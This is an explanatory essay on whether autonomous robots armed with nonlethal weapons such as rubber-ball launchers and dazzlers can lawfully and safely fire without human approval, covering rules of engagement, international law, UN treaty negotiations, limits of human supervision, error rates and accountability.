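The standing rules describe ROE as a tool for commanders that "can never substitute for their sound judgment", so ROE should not be treated as a complete set of instructions. Soldiers also learn ROE through practice scenarios, which Cole and colleagues recommend specifically for checkpoints. Developers can likewise test a robot on hundreds of staged encounters. But a soldier who meets an unrehearsed situation can hesitate and call a superior, whereas the robot will do this only if it can recognise that the situation is unfamiliar.

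### The ethical governor

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues developed the best-known proposal for putting rules of engagement into software. Their "ethical governor" is a program between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. They designed it for lethal weapons, but the same logic could control a rubber-ball launcher.

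The governor uses two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions, drawn mainly from the laws of war, forbid certain attacks. Obligations, drawn from ROE and orders, require an attack on certain targets. The governor permits a shot only under this condition:

fire = no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies

The robot then compares the expected harm to civilians with the military importance of the target. If the harm is too great, the robot looks for another weapon or firing position that would reduce it, and withholds fire if it can't find one. It doesn't shoot unless an obligation to do so is in force, so a gap in its orders leads to inaction.

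Arkin's team tested the idea on simulated drone missions. In one, the drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because its constraints prohibited attacks on such places. The test showed that a program can apply rules of this form consistently once it has the relevant facts. Arkin also argued that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers because they don't feel fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to save themselves. The last reason is especially strong for a nonlethal sentry, which can let an intruder come close without risking a guard's life.

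The main criticism of such systems, made by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and others, is that a real robot has to establish those facts for itself. In the simulation, the software was told that the men were fighters and that the place was a cemetery. At the depot, the governor might contain a flawless rule against shooting people who surrender, but if the recognition software missed one surrender in five, the rule would not protect those people.

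A governor is more convincing as a veto over a person's decision than as a replacement for it. The guard at the depot could select the climber, and the software could still refuse the shot because he was outside the permitted strip or the robot had already fired three rounds. If the software missed a surrender, the guard might notice it before she approved the shot. If her approval weren't required, the robot would fire at the man who had surrendered.

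## What does international law say about autonomous weapons that are not meant to kill?

Rules of engagement can't be looser than the law, so international law limits what the depot commander may let her robot do. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but older law applies to them. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs fighting, while human rights law governs policing, which includes most of what a guard does at a fence.

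### Two meanings of proportionality

Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most here. Distinction means forces may attack only enemy fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing a different weapon.

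In a war, guards may shoot an enemy soldier for being an enemy soldier, so they may shoot one who climbs a depot fence unless he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The proportionality rule protects nearby civilians but does not protect the soldier himself.

In human rights law, proportionality protects the person whom the guard wants to shoot. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of force, officers should try nonviolent means first and match any force to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. If the climber is a thief in peacetime, the guard needs a justification for shooting him in particular, even with a rubber ball. She has to consider what he is doing, whether something milder would work, and whether the likely injury is out of proportion to the harm she wants to prevent.

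Soldiers often act as police. An occupying army has a duty to maintain public order, so the Israeli soldiers who operate the West Bank turrets are mostly policing when they face stone-throwers, although the law of armed conflict would apply to a gun battle in the same street. Peacekeepers also do much of their work as police, unless they become a party to the fighting. The International Court of Justice concluded in 2004 that human rights treaties bind Israel in the occupied territories, which Israel disputes. The United States has long argued that its main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, doesn't apply outside its territory. For a depot abroad, American lawyers would therefore rely more on their own rules and on agreements with the host country.

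Autonomy fits more easily with the law of armed conflict than with human rights law. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. When a robot targets enemy tanks in an empty desert, people can largely settle the legal questions in advance. At the fence, the commander would have to decide at nightfall that it will be necessary to shoot someone she has not yet seen.

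Because the robot's software triggers each shot, its owner has to show that the shot was still necessary when it was fired. The best legal argument for the robot is that razor wire also hurts people without anyone deciding to hurt them, but razor wire is visible and doesn't injure a trespasser who stops.

### When is a nonlethal shot an "attack"?

Many protections for civilians apply only to "attacks". The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The United States hasn't joined the treaty but accepts the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

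An act can meet this definition without killing anyone, and the proportionality rule expressly counts injuries to civilians. If a robot fired rubber balls at civilians to clear a street before an assault, it would very probably be attacking them, which is illegal unless they were taking a direct part in the fighting. A commander also couldn't justify firing into a crowd of fighters and civilians by arguing that the weapon would probably kill nobody. But if the robot fired at a thief who had nothing to do with the war, the shot would count as policing, and human rights standards would apply.

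Weapons with brief effects are harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, treats an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage objects. By analogy, using a dazzler that leaves someone unable to see for half a minute might not count as an attack, because lawyers could disagree about whether temporary loss of sight is an injury. Even if it doesn't count, the 1977 treaty requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, though that duty is much vaguer than a ban on attacking them.

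### What UN bodies expect of police weapons

In 2020, the UN human rights office published nonbinding guidance that applies the principles of necessity and proportionality to particular less-lethal weapons used in law enforcement. Under the guidance, police should generally fire impact projectiles only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent person, and only to deal with an imminent threat of injury.

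Under that standard, the depot robot shouldn't shoot most trespassers. A man who climbs the fence to steal copper cable and ignores two warnings is breaking the law, but he isn't threatening to injure anyone. The American rules for guards are more permissive, since they allow reasonable nonlethal force to defend property. Under the UN standard, the robot would have to recognise violence, which is harder than checking whether someone is inside the fence.

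In a 2016 report on managing protests, UN special rapporteurs Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that "require no meaningful human control" and said police should use remotely controlled force only "with the greatest caution". Neither recommendation is limited to lethal weapons.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded in 2020 that police at protests must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. This clearly rules out an autonomous robot with a rifle, but it may not rule out one with a rubber-ball launcher, because the committee referred only to lethal force.

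Courts can hold governments responsible even when nobody dies. In *Abdullah Yaşa and Others v. Turkey* (2013), a tear gas canister had hit a 13-year-old boy in the face during a demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights found that police had fired it directly at the demonstrators, violating the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. It also criticised Turkey for lacking detailed rules on using the canisters. If a robot fired the canister, the state would still have to explain who decided the shot was necessary and what rules they followed.

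The 1990 principles also require officers to get medical help to anyone they injure as soon as possible. An unsupervised robot could shoot a man in the eye and leave him without help until morning. At a minimum, the robot would have to detect that he was hurt and call for help.

### Irritant rounds

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare". It defines them as chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Tear gas and pepper spray normally qualify. The convention allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

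As a result, if enemy troops storm the depot's fence, the guards may shoot them with rifles but may not use pepper balls to drive them into the open. The convention permits pepper balls against a thief who climbs the fence in peacetime, though human rights law still limits their use. One reason for the wartime ban is that soldiers who see a gas cloud can't tell what is in it and may respond with something deadlier. Another is that troops can use an irritant to force people out of cover and then shoot them.

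In November 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench on the front line contained CS gas.

The convention doesn't define "method of warfare", and states disagree about its limits. The American order of 1975 allows some defensive uses in war with the president's approval, but other countries dispute several of these. An autonomous robot would have to classify the encounter before selecting its ammunition. That is partly a legal judgment about the wider situation, and images from a camera at the fence aren't enough to make it. The simplest solution is for a person to unload the pepper balls when fighting reaches the area, rather than let the robot switch between the two settings by itself.

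### Dazzlers

A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons if one of their intended combat functions is to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. It defines permanent blindness as irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200 feet.

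A dazzler that temporarily overwhelms a person's sight is therefore legal under the protocol, even if it permanently blinds someone by accident. But armed forces must take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use any laser system. The main precaution is distance, because a laser beam spreads out and becomes less intense as it travels. A rough formula for the distance beyond which a brief exposure is safe is:

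safe distance ≈ √(4P ÷ πE) ÷ θ

P is the laser's power, E is the highest safe intensity and θ is the angle at which the beam spreads. For the quarter of a second that people usually need to blink or look away, the standard limit for visible light is about 25 watts per square metre. A hypothetical dazzler with a power of 0.25 watts and a spread of 0.005 radians would therefore have a safe distance of about 23 m. At a fence 18 m away, its beam would be about 1.6 times as intense as the limit. The limit has a wide safety margin, so this wouldn't normally blind anyone, but it would use up part of that margin.

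A robot with a rangefinder can switch off its dazzling beam whenever someone comes within 23 m, faster and more reliably than a tired guard could. This protects people's eyes but does not settle whether dazzling them was justified.

### Does a treaty on "lethal" weapons cover rubber balls?

The laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Since 2014, its members have been discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems". If they agree on a new protocol, its effect on nonlethal robots may depend on what they mean by "lethal".

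A group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement from 2024 to 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told observers in January 2026 that he had removed the text defining "lethal". The resulting draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes autonomous weapons systems as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The draft doesn't exclude a system merely because someone can use it without killing anyone, for example to injure people or damage objects.

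In the final session, which began on 31 August, South Korea proposed adding the words "with lethal force" to the main description. Australia supported this, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate wanted the text to cover lethal weapons that people use in nonlethal ways, but to make clear that the system must be capable of lethal force.

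Panama objected that the law of armed conflict protects civilians from injury as well as death, and that it does not define "lethal force". Its delegate asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb without killing her. Ireland and Mexico also opposed the addition, and New Zealand worried that it could make the description too narrow. The chair still included the phrase in his revised draft because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it.

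Before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair recorded a shared understanding of this paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the description doesn't depend on "the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function". It depends instead on what the system can do. The Pentagon, by contrast, classifies a weapon as nonlethal by its design and primary use, so the Pentagon's label alone would not exclude a robot from the UN description.

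The table shows a plausible reading of each version for three robots that select people and fire by themselves.

| Robot | Draft of December 2025 | With "lethal force" added |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mm launcher loaded with sponge rounds, but able to fire explosive grenades | Covered | Covered, because it is capable of lethal force |
| Launcher that can fire only rubber balls | Probably covered, because it can injure | Disputed, because the balls can kill but are not meant to |
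| Dazzler | Unclear | Probably not covered |

The sponge-round robot is the easiest case because it could kill if someone changed its ammunition. A strict capability test suggests that the rubber-ball robot is covered, since a ball to the head can be fatal. But almost any weapon can kill someone by bad luck. If that were enough, adding "lethal force" would exclude very little, and the countries that insisted on the phrase presumably wanted it to exclude more.

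A system can still fit the description when people choose the characteristics of its possible targets in advance, so the depot commander couldn't avoid the description by setting limits at nightfall. The exception is a system for which people have themselves determined the specific target or group, such as a particular formation. The chair revised this exception to address systems that lie dormant for a long time after someone has chosen their targets.

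Even if the description covers the robot, the December draft doesn't require approval of each shot. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", through measures such as limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, which are similar to the limits the commander already sets. The draft would also do little about police robots, because it applies within the scope of the CCW, which deals with armed conflict.

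### The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants stricter rules. In August, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

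The depot robot would clearly meet the condition about targeting people. But the proposed wording prohibits "LAWS", short for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The robot fires only rubber balls, so whether the ban applied to it would depend on how the argument over "lethal" was settled.

The ICRC gives three main reasons for the ban, and they don't apply equally to nonlethal weapons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such systems would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also mentions the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The concern about no quarter is much weaker for a rubber ball, because a soldier hit while surrendering will usually live, though hitting him may still be illegal.

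The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons, if developed, may also be used in law enforcement and other security work, where human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It concludes that such use would "likely be incompatible" with that law. This argument applies fully to nonlethal robots, because firing rubber balls reduces the injury but doesn't help the robot judge whether a shot is necessary.

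Its third reason is that armed groups, criminals or abusive governments might acquire or modify these weapons. Nonlethal robots may be easier to sell and export, and some, like the sponge-round robot, could become lethal with a change of ammunition.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent for a ban that doesn't depend on killing. It defines them as mines that are set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact and that will "incapacitate, injure or kill". The ICRC's proposal uses similar wording for the trigger but leaves out the effects. If negotiators wanted to cover nonlethal robots clearly, they could add the treaty's wording on effects.

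### The American objection and the November decision

The United States has argued for years that existing law is enough. In a 2018 working paper for the talks, it said that the law of armed conflict doesn't require human control as such, and that the issue is whether a machine carries out the intentions of its commanders and operators. On this view, a new standard of control could prohibit a weapon that carries out those intentions more accurately than a person could.

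This concern is reasonable for air defence guns, which may protect ships better if no one has to approve each shot, but it is less persuasive for robots that shoot people at a fence. The commander may intend the robot to shoot only people who pose a threat, but the robot can do so only if it can recognise a threat. Even if the robot obeyed the commander perfectly, that would not make a shot necessary under human rights law.

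Russia and Türkiye share the objection. In the September transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia says it sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye accepted the experts' report on the understanding that its references to control create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

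The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the decision and noted that, a month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument.

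CCW members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a ban on targeting people even if nearly all the others want one. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as opponents of anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s after CCW members agreed only to restrict the mines. The mine ban treaty now binds most countries, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

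## Can a supervisor who does not approve each shot still control the robot?

The Pentagon's directive and the UN draft do not rule out robots that fire without human approval of each shot. A guard at the depot might instead watch the video and have a button to stop the robot. A wrongful shot will go ahead unless she notices that the robot is about to fire, understands whom it is aiming at, decides that the shot is wrong, and presses the button in time.

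### Three seconds to stop a shot

Suppose the robot detects a man 25 m away who is running towards it at 5 m/s. The commander has let it skip the two spoken warnings for anyone who runs at it, because they take 8 seconds and he will arrive in 5:

25 m ÷ 5 m/s = 5 s

The guard has less time than that, because the robot fires before the man arrives. If it fires when he is 10 m away, he has covered 15 m, which gives her 3 seconds if he runs at 5 m/s and almost 11 if he walks at 1.4 m/s.

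No published experiment appears to have timed guards trying to stop an armed robot. The closest evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. One analysis of 520 cases found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times run from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. If the guard is as fast as the average driver and her video arrives 0.3 seconds late, she reacts after 3.02 seconds, which is just too late to stop the robot.

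Data on real cars from four manufacturers give a lower average takeover time of about 1.1 seconds, so an alert guard might well intervene in time. But some drivers take much longer than the average, so the person in front of the robot could be depending on a guard who reacts too slowly.

The comparison with drivers may be too pessimistic, because pressing a stop button is easier than steering around an obstacle. In another respect it is too optimistic, because a takeover request means that the car needs help, while the guard's alert means only that the robot is about to fire and sounds the same whether the robot is aiming at a thief or an electrician.

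Her task is closer to noticing what car researchers call a silent failure, in which the car makes a mistake without alerting the driver. Drivers are bad at this. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In another experiment, even drivers who were watching the road drifted out of their lane.

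Better displays can help a supervisor notice the robot's mistakes. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator where the automated car failed without warning. Marking the objects that the car had detected did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, while showing the car's intended path did most to build trust. Extra trust does not help the depot's guard when the robot is wrong, so her screen should show how the robot has classified a person, as well as where it is aiming. If the label "intruder" appears over a man with a ladder and a tool belt, she has a chance to spot the mistake.

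She could also have more time. An alert when the runner is 100 m away would give her 18 seconds instead of 3, but it would also go off for people who are only passing by. Liang and colleagues note that drivers can mistake very early requests to take over for false alarms, and that they take over less well when given an unnecessarily long time. A second fence that takes 15 seconds to climb would give the guard the same 18 seconds without extra alerts.

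Reacting quickly isn't enough to control the robot. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. A guard who instantly stopped every shot would protect all the electricians but make the robot's weapon useless.

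Experience may not make guards quicker to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels and to help when it got into difficulty. Novices stepped in earlier, while more experienced people gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself. Only five people were in the most experienced group, and nobody was in danger. Still, a guard who gives an armed robot the same extra time could fail to stop it from shooting someone by mistake, such as an electrician working on the site.

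### One guard and six robots

Armed forces want autonomy partly because they expect to have too many robots for human operators to control individually, according to van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. That also means less of a supervisor's attention for each robot. As an invented example, suppose each robot produces 10 alerts an hour, and the guard needs 20 seconds to deal with each one, including a note in the log:

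1 robot: 10 × 20 s = 200 s, or about 6% of the hour

6 robots: 60 × 20 s = 1,200 s, or about 33% of the hour

If the alerts come at random and she deals with them in order, about one in three will arrive while she is still busy with an earlier one. If the waiting alert is about a runner, the delay could easily use up all 3 seconds.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of many machines. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and had to report the colour of the one that disappeared. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones rose or fell by two between clips, but it dropped when the number jumped by eight. A similar jump could happen at the depot when a colleague goes on a break and hands over her robots.

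Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than judging whether someone is a thief, so the depot can't use the study to work out how many robots one guard can handle. Hunt and colleagues say there is no universal limit, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave. The depot would have to measure its own limit with its own guards and staged intruders.

Dividing the work among several people would help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms, that split its human work into five roles. The commander set objectives and followed the mission on a screen, while a separate operator instructed the swarm. The depot could have a technician deal with flat batteries and stuck wheels so that the guard only has to watch for wrongful shots, but it would then save fewer staff than it hoped.

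### Twenty innocent people for every two intruders

How often the guard has to step in depends on how many harmless people the robot meets. As another invented example, suppose 1,000 people come near the fence in a day, and two of them are intruders. The robot recognises 95% of intruders and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, and it fires at everyone it flags:

intruders fired on: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

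innocent people fired on: 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20

share of targets who are innocent: 20 ÷ (20 + 1.9) ≈ 91%

Therefore, if a robot correctly identifies 98% of innocent people as innocent, about nine in ten of the people it targets are still innocent. The table compares ways to reduce these errors, each applied alone.

| Change | Intruders fired on | Innocent people fired on | Share of targets who are innocent |
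|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 20 | 91% |
| Robot recognises every intruder | 2 | 20 | 91% |
| Robot wrongly flags 1% instead of 2% | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |
| Guard stops half of the mistaken shots | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |
| Robot wrongly flags 0.2% | 1.9 | 2 | 51% |
| Robot fires only inside the fence, where 20 innocent people go | 1.9 | 0.4 | 17% |

Keeping harmless people out of the robot's reach helps most. It helps more than cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, and the commander can do it by drawing a line on a map. Making the robot better at recognising intruders barely helps, because it already misses very few.

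The last row is probably too favourable, because the innocent people inside the fence include electricians and soldiers taking short cuts, who look more like intruders than people on the road do. If the robot wrongly flagged 20% of them, it would fire on four innocent people a day. That is still far fewer than 20, but about two thirds of the people it fired on would be innocent.

The example also assumes that the robot judges each person once. An electrician who works at the fence for eight hours might pass through its view many times. If his risk of being shot at were 2% in each hour, independent of the other hours, his risk over the whole shift would be about 15%.

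### Do people correct a machine that is wrong?

A guard can halve the number of mistaken shots only if she is willing to overrule the robot. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes her less likely to do so. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

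People who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. But the pattern suggests that a guard who knows a little about AI may rely on its advice more than one who knows nothing, so a short introduction to the robot might not make her more careful.

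Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

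Those percentages count every trial with AI advice in these rounds, including those where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These estimates are more relevant to the depot, where the question is what the guard does when the robot makes a mistake.

Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have done so because they were confident in their first answer. Military training might explain why cadets did better when the advice was wrong, but they also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the public.

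The experiment is fairly good evidence about an approve button, because it shows that people often refuse a machine's recommendation. It is much weaker evidence about a stop button, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the researchers could not test whether people fail to act when nothing prompts them. A guard who only watches the robot can allow a wrongful shot by failing to act in this way.

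Making the robot more accurate could make the guard supervising it less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate robot would make fewer mistakes, but the guard might catch a smaller share of them.

The Patriot air-defence system shows how this can go wrong in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The software classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew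 fired in what they believed was self-defence.

People can also make the mistake of distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Requiring people to always distrust the machine would therefore be no safer than requiring them to always trust it.

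A human decision to fire isn't a reliable safeguard either, as the Tornado case shows. TechSpot argues that the final button press on the Bullfrog gun mount "means little", because the operator may be under pressure and rely largely on what the software shows. This goes too far, because a robot that needs approval at least doesn't fire when the guard is looking elsewhere.

The criticism does apply to a guard who approves everything. Whether she falls into that habit probably depends on how often the robot is right. In the example above, nine requests in ten would be mistaken, so she would soon learn to distrust them and might refuse a genuine one. If the robot were right 99 times in 100, she would have little reason to look closely and would probably approve the one mistaken request too.

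### Controls that don't depend on the guard's reactions

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when people have time to think, and making last-minute adjustments as events unfold. The table applies this to the depot.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on area | Shots at people outside the permitted strip | Mistakes about people inside it; errors in the robot's position |
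| Limit on hours | Shots at daytime staff and visitors | Mistakes about people with a good reason to be there at night |
| Limit on shots | Repeated fire caused by one fault | The first wrongful shot |
| Warnings | People who understand and can obey | People who are deaf, injured or confused |
| Hold when the radio link fails | Shots that the guard can no longer stop | Wrongful shots while the link works |
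| Recording | The cause of a mistake, afterwards | Whatever the sensors didn't pick up |
| Review after each firing | A fault that would otherwise injure more people | The first person injured |

A limit on shots has to specify whether it applies per person or per period. The depot commander allowed at most three rounds. If that means three rounds per person, the robot could still shoot at 20 innocent people in one night. A limit of three per night would prevent this, but an intruder could send an accomplice to use up the rounds first.

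Review works best if the robot cannot fire again until the review is finished. In the example with 1,000 people, the first person the robot fires on has a 91% chance of being innocent. If someone watches the recording after each firing and switches the robot off at the first mistake, the robot will fire on one innocent person in total instead of 20 a day. This protects people much better than having a guard stop half of the mistaken shots. However, a second intruder can walk in during the review.

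To hold fire after a link failure, the robot must be able to detect the failure. The control station can send a short signal every half second, and the robot can lock its launcher if none arrives for a full second. The robot might still fire during that second, and the guard couldn't stop it, so the delay should be as short as the radio allows without constant false alarms. A Department of Defense directive lists degraded communications among the possible causes of a weapon's failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences, but it doesn't specifically require a hold.

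A robot that holds fire whenever it loses contact with its supervisor gives up one of the main advantages of autonomy, and an intruder could disarm it with a jammer. At a fixed fence, the depot can avoid most of this problem by running a cable to the robot, and a robot that holds fire can still sound its siren. A patrol robot far from its base can't use a cable, so its commander has to decide whether it should hold fire when jammed, which lets an enemy disarm it, or be allowed to fire when nobody can stop it.

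### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

If the robot mistakes an electrician for an intruder and blinds him in one eye with a rubber ball, several people have contributed to the injury, including the guard, the commander, the developers and the officials who approved the robot. It can be difficult or impossible to hold any one of them morally responsible, which Van Diggelen and colleagues call the "problem of many hands".

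If the guard was watching six robots and had 3 seconds to press the stop button, she did not have real control. Having the button still makes her the easiest person to blame, and Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that an operator in this position becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design. Blaming her would be fairer if she recognised the electrician, had 11 seconds to act and did nothing.

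The commander has a stronger duty than the guard to foresee the problem, though the Pentagon's directive requires both of them to use "appropriate care". If the commander knew about the repair and left the robot on, she failed in that duty. This does not necessarily make her a criminal, since criminal offences usually require intent, knowledge, recklessness or serious negligence. The legal doctrine under which commanders are punished for their subordinates' crimes also does not fit this case well, because a robot can't commit a crime.

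The developers would be more to blame if they had hidden test results showing that the robot often mistook workers for intruders. American law makes it hard to sue military contractors over a design. The 1988 Supreme Court decision *Boyle v. United Technologies* generally gives a contractor a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company would probably keep this defence if it disclosed the test results, but might lose it if it hid them. Disclosure would also shift responsibility towards the officials who accepted the risk.

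The state is responsible under international law for the conduct of its armed forces, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It is therefore the most natural source of compensation, but the electrician may still struggle to get any. People can sue the US government for some negligence by its employees, but not over claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. If the depot were abroad, he might have to rely on a military claims office or on the agreement with the host country.

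If a person approved each shot, investigators would know who decided to fire, but she might have relied on the robot's wrong classification of the target and had only seconds to check it. A written order, issued before anyone switches the robot on, could help them more. It should name the person who accepted the robot's error rate and the person who set its limits, and state how many robots one guard may watch. The robot's log should record its settings, how it classified the target, and whether a stop signal arrived. If the guard was watching six robots when the order allowed two, investigators should start with whoever drew up the shifts.

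## Does a nonlethal weapon make it acceptable to leave out the human?

The simplest argument for letting a robot fire a nonlethal weapon without human approval of each shot is that if the depot's robot hits an electrician by mistake, he is bruised but alive. Defenders can add that a robot can wait before firing because it has no life to protect, that milder weapons make force less severe overall, and that rubber balls are a safe way to test the software before it is used with bullets.

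### How often do rubber and plastic bullets kill?

In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (2017), Haar, Iacopino and colleagues reviewed 26 articles on rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. The articles covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. The survivors had 2,135 injuries, and 71% of these were severe, which the researchers defined as needing professional medical care.

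The death rate of about 3% in these studies doesn't apply to everyone the projectiles hit, because medical studies start with people who reach a hospital or a mortuary. They leave out shots that miss and people who go home with a bruise. Some of the 26 studies looked only at the worst cases. One covered 17 people, all of whom died, and another covered 154 people with eye wounds, all of whom were permanently disabled. Those two studies account for almost a third of the deaths and just over half of the disabilities. Without them, the share of people who died drops from 2.7% to 2.0%, and the share with a disability from 15% to 8%. Haar and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't give a precise estimate of how common these outcomes are.

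Lethal in Disguise's *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), a follow-up by campaign groups, adds 19 studies published from 2016 to 2021. They cover another 2,190 people, of whom 12 died and at least 945 were permanently injured. Together, the two reviews cover 4,174 people and 65 deaths. But 76% of the people in the newer studies were hit by metal birdshot that police fired in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and metal projectiles caused all 12 deaths. The newer figures are poor evidence about a robot that fires rubber balls.

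Rubber and plastic projectiles can kill. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, a study of how to test such projectiles, mentions two people who died in Menglian, China, in 2008 after rubber projectiles fired by police hit them in the chest.

To estimate the risk per shot, researchers need to know how many shots people fired. Northern Ireland has unusually good records of this. Hansard's *Plastic and Rubber Bullets*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists 124,829 rounds that the police and army fired between 1970 and November 1998, and gives the number of deaths as 16. Melaugh, in *List of People Killed by 'Rubber' and 'Plastic' Bullets*, counts 17 deaths, eight of them children. With the higher number:

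124,829 rounds ÷ 17 deaths ≈ 7,300 rounds per death

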